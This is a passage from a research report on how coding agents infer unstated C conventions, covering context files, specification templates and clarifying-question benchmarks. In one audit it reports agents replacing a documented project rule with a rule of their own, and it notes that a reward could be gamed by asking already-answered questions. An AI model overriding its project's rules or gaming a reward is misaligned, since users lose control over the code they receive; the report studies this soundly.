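The test for a match was strict, requiring either identical source code or compiled code that a tool could show to be equivalent. Yang and colleagues also read DeepSeek's other patches that compiled and accepted many of them as complete and free of new defects. With those included, DeepSeek succeeded on about 69% of the tasks where the old driver failed to compile and about 9% of the 182 where it still compiled. It left the driver unchanged in 109 of those 182 tasks. When DeepSeek was told where the old functions were, its strict matches on those tasks rose from 6 to 19.

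These models didn't have to guess the dialect, since they were given the exact version of the kernel. Mostly, they failed to recognize that kernel programmers now preferred something else. Dialects can change slowly, which makes the current preference harder to identify. The string-copying function `strscpy` entered the kernel in 2015, and 49 developers sent 159 patches to replace the older `strlcpy` before it disappeared. A model trained on the kernel's history has encountered many uses of both. However, the researchers deliberately withheld the commit history and other drivers' updates, which is where a kernel developer would look for the current preference. An agent with the full repository might do considerably better.

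None of these studies includes the simplest test, which is to request a C function with and without the words "in Linux kernel style" and see whether `kstrdup` and `-ENOMEM` appear. Current models would probably pass. A harder test would check whether the rest of the function also follows kernel conventions.

### The best blind guess

Even without any clue, a model's default might suit most people. Suppose requesters want portable ISO C (A) with probability 0.40, GLib (B) with probability 0.35, and fixed-size arrays in the MISRA manner (C) with probability 0.25. The model has to coordinate with someone whose convention it can't see. If it always writes A, it succeeds 40% of the time. If it instead picks each dialect as often as people want it, it succeeds with probability

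0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.0625 = 34.5%

No other mix of the three dialects succeeds more often than always choosing A. If the model picks the dialects with probabilities *q*A, *q*B and *q*C, it succeeds with probability 0.40*q*A + 0.35*q*B + 0.25*q*C. This is a weighted average of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, so it can't be more than 0.40. Defaulting to A is therefore the best strategy, but it still gives 60% of requesters the wrong dialect. A more capable model would do no better unless it had more information.

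The advantage reverses if the requester sees several programs. With three programs whose dialects are picked in proportion to demand, the chance that at least one is in the wanted dialect is about 71%. With a fixed default it is still 40%, because all three use the same dialect. Semantic collapse similarly reduces the chance that at least one program makes the behavioural choice the requester wanted.

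These figures assume that every requester wants exactly one dialect, but many people would be happy with any of the three. If half of all requesters would, always choosing A satisfies 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 70% of them. This is the best reply to premise 4. Many people who ask for a small C program never complain about its dialect, probably because they only want the ten words.

A default also helps only if it is the most popular option. A model that always wrote C would satisfy 25% of those who care. The models that Twist and colleagues tested used Python more often than programmers do, so a default can differ from common practice. Wang and colleagues compared 1,179 correct Python functions from five models with the versions in the original projects. The most common difference was in which ready-made functions the code called. The models' styles generally resembled one another. These results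 suggest that the models' shared habits weren't simply those of the programmers. The differences weren't mistakes, because each task had only one human version to compare with and the projects had no particular style requirements.

Even a weak clue is worth more than any blind strategy. Suppose 60% of the people who want C mention a "device", compared with 10% of those who want B and 5% of those who want A. The model should then write C when it sees the word and A when it doesn't, which succeeds with probability

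0.25 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.95 = 53%

One unreliable word has raised the success rate by 13 percentage points.

### A stranger with the same sentence

A freelance programmer who doesn't know the client has the same chance of guessing right as the model, and years of experience with GLib won't reveal whether this client uses it. So the argument shows that a sentence from an unknown author contains too little information for any reader.

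In practice, a programming request seldom reaches a random programmer. Someone who needs a kernel driver looks for a kernel developer, so the developer has most of the missing information before reading the request. A general-purpose model receives requests from everybody, and a client's choice of one model over another provides almost no information about the conventions the client expects, especially if the models have similar habits.

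Boykis thinks that programmers also draw on what former colleagues taught them. In the Normcore Tech essay, she compares her memories of those colleagues to a radio station that plays good advice while she works. One told her to keep her code legible for others, and another told her to avoid fancy tools. This is a nice description of how a programmer acquires good defaults, which may well be better than a model's. But hardly any of the advice she lists would help her guess which dialect a stranger uses.

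The freelancer can also ask questions, and so can a model. Clark and Brennan note that speakers sometimes know too little about their listener to phrase something properly, so they try anyway and invite correction. The client likewise may not know that the model would write portable C unless told otherwise, so they can't tell what they need to say.

### Files, memory and past conversations

Premise 3 is about a bare prompt, but much of a coding agent's work starts with more information than that. Supplying a model with outside information is sometimes called *knowledge grounding*, as in *Bridging Information Gaps in Dialogues With Grounded Exchanges Using Knowledge Graphs* (2024). When that information is a repository, it usually determines the dialect, since agents mostly follow the conventions of nearby code. An agent working in Ann's project would be in much the same position as Ben was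 on his first day.

When there are no files, a model can use its memory of past conversations to identify the person, but memory is a less dependable guide than files. Suppose Ann writes GLib code at work and teaches an evening class in portable C. If nine of her last ten requests were for GLib, a model that remembers them would reasonably write GLib again, but it would be wrong whenever she was preparing a lesson. The right dialect depends on where the code will be used as well as on who is asking. Ann's silence about an earlier program is also poor evidence that she approved of it, because she may have rewritten half of it without telling the model.

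Naur would say that models still lack the theory of the program, which he claims nobody can rebuild from its text and documentation alone. His reason is that changing a program well depends on seeing how a new demand resembles what the program already does, and he thinks no set of rules can capture such resemblances. That reasoning doesn't obviously exclude language models, which learn resemblances from examples without anyone writing down the criteria.

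The story of group B is harder to dismiss, though it is a single anecdote that predates language models. Group B had about as much written material as an agent could be given, and advice from the people who had built the original compiler rescued their design. But group B were human programmers, so the story is about outsiders in general. An agent that had worked on the compiler for years, with access to every review and correction, might reasonably count as an insider. It is an open question whether its stored notes would amount to a theory in Naur's sense.

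Some of what insiders know never gets into any file. Ann may have heard in a meeting that the word counter must run on a small device next year. If she hasn't written this down or mentioned it, neither a new colleague nor an agent has any reason to use fixed-size arrays now.

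## Writing the conventions down

Ann could write down what she heard in the meeting. If she says in her request that the word counter must run on a small device without `malloc`, an agent no longer has to guess how to store the table. Programmers write such requirements in the request itself, in a template they fill in beforehand, or in a context file that stays in the repository.

### One programmer's rules for C

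Jack Stouffer, in *My LLM Prompt For Writing C*, published a set of instructions for models that write C. They fall into four groups:

| Kind of rule | What Stouffer asks for |
|---|---|
| Standard | C11 |
| Style | Allman braces, which sit on lines of their own; no `if` inside another `if`; no early `return`; flags that record which steps have succeeded |
| Memory | cleanup at the end of each function, where it always runs |
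| Design | a program as a series of steps that transform data; plain data structures; little effort to hide their contents from other code; errors reported through return values and not through `errno`, a standard variable that holds the latest error code |

Under these rules, `table_add` might look like this:

```c
int table_add(struct table *t, const char *word)
{
    size_t n = strlen(word) + 1;
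    char *copy = malloc(n);
    bool copied = copy != NULL;

    bool full = t->used == t->size;
    size_t size = t->size ? 2 * t->size : 64;
    struct entry *items = NULL;

    if (copied && full && size <= SIZE_MAX / sizeof *items)
    {
        items = realloc(t->items, size * sizeof *items);
    }
    bool grown = items != NULL;

    if (grown)
    {
        t->items = items;
        t->size = size;
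    }
    bool stored = copied && (!full || grown);

    if (stored)
    {
        memcpy(copy, word, n);
        t->items[t->used].word = copy;
        t->items[t->used].count = 1;
        t->used++;
    }
    else
    {
        free(copy);
    }
    return stored ? 0 : -1;
}
```

This function behaves the same as the earlier ISO version, which breaks Stouffer's rules with two early returns and two nested `if` statements. Stouffer wants programmers to be able to read the flags in a debugger to see how far the function got, and to add cleanup code at the end knowing that it will run. A kernel reviewer would probably still object, because kernel programmers normally leave a function as soon as something fails. The prompt describes one person's conventions, so it would be a poor guide for somebody else's project.

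Stouffer's rules also leave much of the word counter open. Of the seven choices in the table at the start of this report, they settle the C standard and, more or less, the handling of errors, which reduces the 1,296 programs to 216. All six output behaviours remain, with 36 programs each, because the rules don't define a word or cover ties. They don't name a library either. The GLib version of `table_add` contains no `if` and no `return`, so it meets most of the rules trivially, although it ends the program when memory runs out.

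Stouffer wrote the prompt for C code in general, so none of this is a fault in it. A rule for handling ties is specific to one program, and somebody has to think of it for each program.

### Filling in a template

A template could help people remember which rules to think about. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) tested this with 72 people who had taken a course in requirements engineering. Each wrote a small Python program with ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model. Half the programs had to suggest meeting times, and the other half had to check whether a set of requests could share limited resources. The task descriptions were deliberately loose. One required meetings to fall within "typical working hours" without specifying the hours.

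The participants worked in three groups of 24. One group could start prompting straight away. Another first filled in a light template, with headings for the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The third filled in a fuller template, which also had headings for edge cases, tie-breaking rules, things the program must not do, and *invariants* (conditions that must hold in every valid run). The researchers supplied only the headings, so the participants had to work out the rules themselves. Onagh and Nayebi then ran 33 hidden tests on each program.

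| Average result | No template | Light template | Full template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests failed, out of 33 | 21.5 | 19.7 | 11.4 |
| Failure rate on tests of invariants | 93% | 85% | 31% |
| Failure rate on tests of constraints | 76% | 71% | 51% |
| Failure rate on tests of unsupported assumptions | 58% | 50% | 24% |
| Failure rate on tests of edge cases | 48% | 48% | 31% |
| Failure rate on tests of ties | 8% | 0% | 0% |

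The light template reduced failures by 8.7% and the full one by 47.2%. Ties caused little trouble in any group. The light template had no heading for ties, but it included a request for the order of the output, which may have been enough of a reminder.

The difference between the three groups is highly significant in a simple comparison. In a second analysis, which adjusted for the task, the full template still roughly halved the failures, but the result was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even with the full template, only one program in 24 passed every test.

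The benefit probably came partly from planning as well as from writing. Onagh and Nayebi acknowledge that they measured the effect of the whole exercise, including the planning. In their prompts to the model, participants with the full template mentioned only 60% of what they had written down, and those with the light template only 45%. The tests also depend on the researchers' judgement, because they are based partly on "plausible domain rules", so a participant who wrote down unusual working hours and got a program that followed them could still fail.

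The study also tries to identify which headings matter most. Invariants and prohibitions were associated with more passed tests, and acceptance criteria with fewer. Onagh and Nayebi suggest that harder specifications more often included acceptance criteria. A simpler explanation is that only the light template, as printed, had a heading for acceptance criteria, and only the full template had headings for invariants and prohibitions. These associations may therefore just reflect the difference between the groups.

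After the participants had finished, the researchers added a requirement, for example that meetings on Fridays could no longer start after 15:00. In eight of the 72 revised programs, at least one test that had passed before now failed. Two of these programs came from the group without a template, two from the light group and four from the full group. Onagh and Nayebi conclude that full specifications made such regressions more common but shallower. The averages they report imply that the affected programs lost about 1 test each in the group without a template, 4.5 in the light group and 1 in the full group, so the full group's regressions were shallower only than those of two programs in the light group. The full group also had almost twice as many passing tests to lose as the group without a template.

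Participants also predicted how well their programs would do. Those without a template overestimated their pass rate by 23 percentage points, and those with the light template overestimated it by 6. Those with the full template underestimated it by 22 points. Their predictions were about as far off as those of the group without a template, although Onagh and Nayebi call them better calibrated. Underestimating is safer, though, since someone who distrusts a program is more likely to check it.

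The hidden tests cover only behavioural choices. Nobody measured whether the templates led to code that a maintainer would accept.

### What projects write for agents

Implementation choices suit a context file better, because they usually apply to the whole project. The agent loads the file at the start of each session, so nobody has to repeat the rules. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) searched 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories in October 2026 for the two most common kinds, AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, and found at least one in 26.3% of them. The share was 40.8% for TypeScript and 13.0% for C, the lowest of the thirteen languages.

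The typical project's instructions ran to 818 words. Models sorted the individual statements by subject. Of the projects that had such files, 74.4% had rules about code conventions, 72.6% had rules about building the program, and about half had instructions for the agent to verify its work before declaring it done. The exact percentages are uncertain, because the models had chosen the same subject area for only 43% to 50% of the 60 statements that Zarzycki checked by hand.

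A written rule can include things that code cannot show, such as its reason and its limits. Suppose the older loops in the word counter exist because one customer's compiler accepts only C89. The project could record this in three lines:

```
Code in src/ must compile as C89, because one customer's
compiler accepts nothing newer.
Code in tests/ may use C99.
```

An agent that reads these lines can use the newer style in a test, and if that customer later leaves, a programmer will know that the rule can be removed. However, 74.0% of the instructions in the census had no stated reason, and only about half of the projects stated an exception to any of their rules.

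Not all of this text records what the developers know. In 15.8% of the projects, the files contained wording typical of a command that makes the agent write its own context file. An agent that writes the file from the code can't include what Ann heard in a meeting. Developers may add that kind of knowledge later, and in 81.8% of the projects the instructions had been edited since they were created.

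### Whether agents do as the files say

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared context files with the changes that agents later made. The study used 621 versions of these files from 268 repositories, along with 6,541 commits (saved changes) by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. A model extracted 14,902 possible instructions from the files. Fewer than half were clear, concrete and possible to check from the changed files. For example, "Run the linter" is clear, but the changed files don't show whether the agent ran it.

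Another model then wrote a small script to check each remaining instruction. For an instruction about how to name functions, for example, the script would check the function names in each commit. Voria and colleagues ended up with 2,053 instructions that had both an accepted script and at least one commit to check.

On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the relevant commits, but they followed 54.4% of instructions every time and 37.3% never. The average was 64% for instructions about implementation details and 49% for those about testing. Copilot followed instructions more often (66%) than Claude Code (52%) or Codex (51%).

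The split is sharp partly because many instructions had few relevant commits. Half had three or fewer, and a quarter had only one, which forces a rate of 0% or 100%. But the split persisted among instructions with at least five commits.

Faulty scripts are a bigger problem. Voria and colleagues inspected 94 of them and found that only 71.3% did what they were supposed to. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the context file as a literal requirement. A script like that would fail almost every commit, so agents probably did follow some of the instructions they were recorded as "never" following. Other scripts reported success when there was nothing to check, and the researchers could filter out only some of those cases.

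The study also has no comparison with commits made without a context file. An agent that copies the naming style of nearby code will comply with a naming rule that the code already follows, whether or not it has read the rule. The best evidence that a written rule changes behaviour is still Zhu and colleagues' experiment, in which agents followed a rule in a context file even though every example in the code broke it.

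### Whether the files help

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* whether context files help agents complete tasks. They used 300 tasks from popular Python projects that had no context files, and 138 new tasks from 12 less well-known projects whose developers had written their own. Four agents, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, tried the tasks without a context file and with one written by either the project's developers or the agents themselves.

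Files written by agents lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, while files written by developers raised it by 2.4%. All of these changes could easily be due to chance. The agents' files also increased the cost of a task by 20% to 23%, mainly because the agents ran more tests and read more of the project.

The agents did follow the instructions. They used the Python tool `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. Descriptions of the project's layout did not help the agents find the right files sooner, though companies that make agents recommend including them. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to write down only what an agent could not learn from the repository, such as an unusual convention.

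Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, got a similar result with newer models in a much smaller study of 17 tasks. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.3% of its runs without a context file and 55.6% with one. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 58.8% without one and 56.9% with one. Khatri calculated that the study had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference.

Khatri examined the near misses and concluded that the agents lacked skill, not knowledge of the project. In one case the program should have renewed a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri says no secret knowledge would have settled the choice between these two designs. But if the task description didn't specify one, the choice was open, and a sentence in the request might have settled it.

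These results don't show that context files are useless for conventions. Both studies count a task as a success if the program passes its tests. Implementation choices, by definition, don't affect whether a program passes, so a file that settled all of them would not raise the score. Gloaguen and colleagues also had a model rewrite the descriptions of their new tasks in detail, because many of the originals were too vague to test. That removed many of the behavioural gaps that a context file might have filled.

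The clearest benefit in Khatri's study was time saved, which didn't affect the score. One project's file warned that the full set of tests takes over twenty minutes. With the warning, Claude ran the full set 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7, and finished in 34 minutes instead of 45. The comparison covers only five tasks, but the tests' running time is the sort of fact that an agent could not learn from the code without wasting time first.

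Context files might also influence the choice of libraries. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (Lulla and Zhang, 2026) describes a plan to test this but has no results yet. Lulla and Zhang will give Claude Code and Codex a file that favours existing libraries, one that favours custom code, or no file. They will also compare preferences with prohibitions.

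### Instructions from the agent's maker

A project's context file is never the only set of instructions an agent receives. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, intercepted the first message that each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to its model. Each time, they typed the same 21-character request in an empty folder. In one recent release of Claude Code, that request made up 0.03% of a message of about 74,000 characters. Almost all the rest came from the agent's maker and mostly described the tools the model could use. Real requests are longer, but a sentence about a word counter would still be a tiny part of the total.

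Some of these instructions settle implementation choices. Anthropic changed Claude Code's rule on comments five times. In 186 of the 493 captured releases, the rule was to add no comments unless the user asked for them. In more recent releases, the rule is to use about as many comments as the surrounding code does. A user who updated the agent could therefore get differently commented code from the same request, model and context file.

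The maker's instructions can also contradict the project's. All but one of the captured Claude Code releases included an instruction to credit Claude in commit messages. In Zarzycki's census, 7.4% of the files with rules about commit messages forbade such credits, about twice as many as required them. Paixão and colleagues recorded the instructions but not how the models responded to them, so their study doesn't show which instruction an agent would follow.

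### Dijkstra's objection

All of the remedies above rely on ordinary prose. In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* that prose is the wrong medium for instructing machines. He was responding to people who found programming tedious and hoped that a machine that understood English would take over part of the work. Dijkstra replied that the total amount of work depends on the interface, because communicating across it takes work too, and a badly chosen interface can leave both the person and the machine with more to do.

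He thought formal notation was worth the trouble because its few simple rules exclude many kinds of nonsense that are almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. He wrote that what people call the naturalness of their own language is mostly the ease of making "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". He also made the sweeping claim, in half a sentence, that Greek mathematics had stalled because it remained verbal.

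Dijkstra was too pessimistic about building machines that accept English, which now exist, but his warning about using them has held up better. The water-level requirement that Berry and colleagues describe looked precise, and neither the engineers nor several experts in ambiguity saw the problem. A programmer writing the condition in C would at least have had to choose between an average and a minimum, though they might have chosen badly.

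In *On the success of ‘natural language programming’*, Brooker (2025) answers that almost every program already begins as a request in natural language. Customers say what they want, and programmers fill the gaps from experience and by asking questions. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, sees the model as a new participant in a conversation that has always taken place. This is a good reply to the claim that prose can't work at all, but it doesn't make the prose more precise, and Brooker accepts that some programs still need formal notation. His example is Paxos, a method by which several computers agree on a value. An ambiguous sentence in a well-known description of it has led programmers to write the same bug repeatedly.

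### When a specification is complete enough

A related objection is that prose precise enough to produce the right program would have to be a program itself. The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez argues this in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026), using the example of Symphony, an OpenAI project that gives tasks to coding agents. OpenAI published a long specification and invited people to have an agent build Symphony from it in any language. Gonzalez points out that the specification contains lists of database fields, formulas and pseudocode. She asked Claude Code to build Symphony from it in Haskell. The result had several bugs, and when she gave it the simple task of creating an empty repository, it ran without making any progress.

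This was a single attempt with an agent from early 2026, so a newer one might succeed. The specification is also only a sixth as long as OpenAI's own version of the program, so it left a lot for whoever wrote the code to decide, and Gonzalez would reply that the attempt failed for that reason.

Hillel Wayne points out in *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* that a specification corresponds to a set of possible programs, while code is one member of that set. The two differ as long as the set has more than one member. Wayne's example is a request for a tool that converts miles to kilometres, which leaves out a huge number of details but may be all the person needs to say.

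In the notation used earlier, *I*(*d*) is the set of programs that fit a description *d*, and *W* is the set that the requester would accept. A description fixes every choice when *I*(*d*) has one member. It fixes every choice that matters as soon as

*I*(*d*) ⊆ *W*

because any program that fits the description is then acceptable. Gonzalez's objection applies to the first goal, but most requesters only need the second.

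Suppose someone who wants the word counter cares about what counts as a word, how ties work and which C standard the program follows, but about nothing else. They could add:

```
A word is an unbroken run of letters, ignoring case.
If words tie for tenth place, print all of them.
Use C99.
```

These lines settle three of the seven choices and leave 1,296 / (3 × 2 × 3) = 72 programs, all acceptable. Together, the lines are far shorter than any of those programs. Leaving the other choices open also helps because models tend to meet fewer requirements when a prompt contains many.

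The difference between the two goals shrinks when nearly every detail matters. Two programs that exchange data have to agree on the position of every field, so a description of the format inevitably looks a lot like code. Parts of Gonzalez's example are like this, because Symphony has to communicate with other services.

Dijkstra's objection also applies to each added line, because wording that resolves one ambiguity can introduce another. Defining a word as "an unbroken run of letters" doesn't settle whether "é" is a letter, so a program that counts "éclair" as "clair" would fit one reading of the definition. The definition also splits "don't" into two words, "don" and "t", which the requester may not want. A sample input with the expected output would settle both points if its writer thought to include an accent and an apostrophe.

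## Asking the user, and reporting the choices made

Ann can only write down the choices she thinks of. For the rest, a model can ask her, or it can choose and tell her what it chose. Asking interrupts her, but she may lose more time later if the model chooses without telling her.

### When a question is worth the interruption

Let *L*₀ be the loss a requester can expect if the model follows its best guess, and *L*₁ the loss they can expect if it asks first and uses the answer. If an interruption costs *c*, the model should ask when

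*L*₀ − *L*₁ > *c*

Decision theorists call the left-hand side the value of information. *L*₁ is usually above zero, because people sometimes misread a question or don't know the answer.

For the word counter's tie rule, suppose (with invented numbers) that the model's best guess is to stop at ten words, but one requester in five wants every tied word. A wrong guess wastes 20 minutes, since the requester may not notice it until they use the list, so *L*₀ is 0.2 × 20 = 4 minutes. If a quarter of the replies are useless, *L*₁ is 0.25 × 4 = 1 minute, so asking saves 3 minutes. Reading and answering the question takes about a minute, so the model should ask.

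By contrast, asking the user to choose between a hash table and a trie isn't worthwhile. If one requester in a hundred would object to the model's choice, and fixing it also takes 20 minutes, *L*₀ is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 minutes, or 12 seconds. Even a perfect answer would save less time than the question takes. Many people who want a word counter also couldn't answer the question.

The result depends on who makes the request. A maintainer whose project forbids `malloc` would lose far more than 12 seconds to the wrong memory policy, but an agent working in that project can often learn the policy from the code without taking any of the maintainer's time. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements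 that users added later, an agent could have inferred 52% from the project itself.

Sometimes the missing information is only in the project. In one of their examples, an online checkout keeps timing out and the user asks for a way to retry the payment. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The user doesn't know this, so asking them wouldn't reveal the problem.

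Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind. GPT-5.6 Sol met every requirement on its first attempt in 64.1% of the tasks when given a full description, but in 10.9% when given only what the user knew. The eight strongest models they tested each lost between 53 and 67 percentage points. The researchers audited 100 failed runs and attributed 72 to mishandled evidence. In 25 of the 100, the agent replaced a documented project rule with one of its own. Looking for the answer before asking the user is good advice, but current agents often do it badly.

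### Asking when the programs disagree

A model also has to notice a choice before it can ask about it. ClarifyGPT, an early tool that its developers tested on GPT-3.5, finds choices by comparing the model's own programs. As Richter and Papadakis describe and simulate it, the procedure is:

1. The model writes several programs for the same request.
2. The tool runs them on the same inputs and groups the ones whose outputs all match.
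3. If there is more than one group, the model writes a question about the difference.
4. The user's answer goes into the description, and the process starts again.
5. Once all the programs fall into one group, the tool returns one of them.

If seven word-counting programs stop at ten words and three print every tied word, the model might ask, "Should I print more than ten words if several tie for tenth place?"

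SpecFix, a related tool, also groups programs by behaviour, but it uses the differences to find and repair the unclear part of the description automatically. This spares the user a question, but the repair can remove the disagreement between the programs without showing which reading the user wanted.

Both tools depend on disagreement between programs, so neither responds when semantic collapse makes all the programs behave alike. To measure the effect of this, Richter and Papadakis ran the ClarifyGPT procedure with GPT-4.1-mini. A second model, which knew the intended program, played the user.

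| Degraded descriptions | Correct without questions | Correct with questions | Shortfall from original descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 36.4% | 51.3% | 24.5 points |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.7% | 51.3% | 24.5 points |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.2% | 13.8% | 62.0 points |
| HumanEval | 71.4% | 82.9% | 1.2 points |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.7 points |

On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, the first question raised the success rate to 46.8%, and later ones added little. In 11% to 50% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, the model had settled on a wrong program from the start, so it never asked the user a question. The small shortfall on LiveCodeBench doesn't show that the method worked, because GPT-4.1-mini solved only about 28% of those problems even from the original descriptions.

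Asking a question often did not lead to a correct program. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, 48.7% of the final programs were wrong. The model had asked no question in fewer than half of these failures, so on about 26% of tasks it asked at least one question and still failed. Richter and Papadakis attribute part of this to the fact that the questions come from differences between candidate programs. Suppose every program for the mixed-list task returns the largest number, but some return nothing for an empty list and others raise an error. The model will ask about empty lists, and the user will have no chance to say that only whole numbers count.

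They also report that detrimental collapse on these tasks rose from 23.0% before any questions to 48.7% at the end. The procedure keeps going until the programs agree, so by the end every failure is a consistent one, including those that began as disagreements. The increase does not by itself show that the questions did harm.

Whatever model it uses, this method will never ask about an implementation choice, which doesn't affect the outputs it compares.

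### How well current agents ask

Newer agents can decide for themselves what to ask, and researchers have built several benchmarks to test them. Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, took 750 short programming problems and made three vaguer versions of each. One version omits the goal, one omits technical constraints, and one replaces a precise term with a vague one. Eleven models then questioned a scripted user. One measure is the share of missing constraints that a model recovers. Another is how quickly it recovers them:

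average turns = (1/|*R*|) × Σ turn(*p*)

where *R* is the set of constraints it recovered and turn(*p*) is the turn in which it settled constraint *p*. GPT5-Coder recovered 95.1% of the missing constraints, in 1.49 turns on average. Its first reply alone covered only 66.1%, so the chance to follow up mattered. Qwen2.5-Coder was the slowest, at 2.40 turns. The average leaves out constraints that a model never recovers, so a model that asked one easy question and stopped would look very quick.

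These problems are smaller than most freelance jobs. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelancing site Upwork, each of which paid at least $4,000. The agent questions a simulated client and then has to build the software without further help. A separate copy of the agent, given the same conversation, answers questions about what the client wanted, so that those questions don't give hints to the copy building the software.

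GPT-6 Astra did best of nine models, scoring 87.5% on the questions about the client's wishes, but its software passed every acceptance test in only 67 of the 100 tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 84.0%, and its software passed every test in 63 tasks. Models that understood the client better also tended to build better software, though a stronger model would probably do better at both. The agents had instructions to clarify critical details, so these results don't show how often they would have asked questions without being told to.

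The original Upwork conversations suggest that early questions can't settle everything. In conversations where some requirements emerged after the first request, an average of 69.2% of those requirements appeared in the first quarter of the recorded exchange. The rest came later, perhaps sometimes because the client hadn't thought of them yet.

*ICAE-Bench*, whose whole-project tasks start from deliberately vague requirements, also tested whether asking more questions helps. On a 50-project subset, the model GLM-5.1 passed 22.9% of the tests when it could ask 8 questions, 37.4% with 16 and 34.4% with 24. As the limit rose, it recovered more of the hidden requirements but also asked more questions that the simulated user couldn't answer. Giving it ready-to-run examples of inputs and expected outputs helped much more, raising the pass rate from 37.4% to 61.8%. The model could have obtained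 the same examples by asking, but having them as files let it check its work immediately.

Some tasks are also hard for reasons that the user's answers would not fix. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) analysed 45,769 tasks in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* and found that difficulty depended mostly on how scattered the required edits were and how large the repository was, and less on the wording of the request. But they measured wording by features such as unclear pronouns and long chains of conjunctions, and a request can have none of these and still omit half the requirements.

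### Training a model to ask fewer, better questions

Several researchers have used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real *issues* (bug reports and feature requests) that developers have checked. The Ambig-SWE benchmark removes information from these issues and lets an agent question a simulated reporter. It scores the information the agent recovers and runs tests on the agent's fix. *Ask or Assume*, another 2026 study, uses a similar set to examine whether agents recognise that an issue lacks crucial context.

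Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) used such issues to work out what makes a question useful and then trained a model to ask useful ones. Removing information from 700 issue descriptions cut an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Missing error messages were most strongly associated with failure, although the ranking is uncertain. A description of the expected behaviour seemed to matter less.

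The researchers then trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the kinds of output that earn a high reward. The reward for a set of questions was the average of four scores:

*r* = ¼ (*r*new + *r*specific + *r*answerable + *r*relevant)

The first score is the share of questions that the issue given to the model doesn't already answer. The second is the share that aren't generic or repetitive, and the third is the share that the full issue can answer. The fourth gives more weight to the kinds of information associated with success. A set of questions that does badly on an early score gets no credit for the later ones. Without this rule, the model could score well on the third measure by asking about things it has already been told.

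The result was CLARITI, a model that only writes questions. A separate agent receives the answers and fixes the issue. They tested it on 250 issues:

| Source of questions | Issues fixed | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| none | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| none, but with the full issue | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by three issues, so the two were about equally useful, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. In one case, a documentation tool produced unwanted spaces in a PDF. CLARITI asked for screenshots, an example that reproduced the problem and the software versions. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces were explicit or came from "TeX glue", a typesetting detail that few people reporting a bug would know.

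Training without the answerability score produced a model that asked 2.5 questions per issue and raised the success rate only to 24.4%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's context. Even with the full reward, only about 37% of CLARITI's questions had an answer in the full issue. A real reporter might know more or less than the full issue contains.

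The reward covers part of the rule for when to ask. Relevance roughly measures how much is at stake, and answerability roughly measures how much the user's reply will reveal. The reward doesn't explicitly penalize interrupting the user, so the number of questions fell indirectly, through the penalties for bad ones.

### Nobody tests questions about libraries and idioms

All of these benchmarks mainly leave out details of behaviour or facts about a bug. None measures whether an agent asks which library, idiom or language edition the user wants. ClarEval uses short, self-contained problems, and SWE-Clar leaves the internal implementation to the agent. ICAE-Bench hides some architectural requirements and has another model rate the code's design, but for general quality rather than for whether it follows the user's habits. ICAE-Bench covers twelve languages, but C is not among them.

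Vijayvargiya and colleagues come closest, with a category for implementation details such as which functions to change. Annotators had found such details missing from 37% of 112 especially unclear issues. But the study counts a fix as successful if it passes the project's tests, so a question counts as relevant only if its topic helps with the tests. Implementation details were the subject of 12.3% of CLARITI's questions, compared with 16.4% of GPT-5's. Training of this kind could make a model less likely to ask Ann whether she uses GLib, because her answer wouldn't change the test results.

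A better test would give a simulated maintainer a private list of conventions and check whether the finished code follows them. Zhu and colleagues' method of classifying each program by the option it uses would work for this.

### When the answers arrive one at a time

Asking questions has another drawback, because models use information less well when it arrives in pieces. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into small parts and had a simulated user reveal at most one part per turn. For example, someone who wants a word counter might first ask for the common words in a file, then say the program should be in C, and then say how many words to print.

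The study tested 15 models, all now old. On average, they scored 39% lower when the instruction was split across several turns than when they got it all at once. Putting all the parts into a single message preserved 95.1% of the original performance, so rewording the instruction explains little of the loss. Two turns were enough to make the two models tested this way less reliable.

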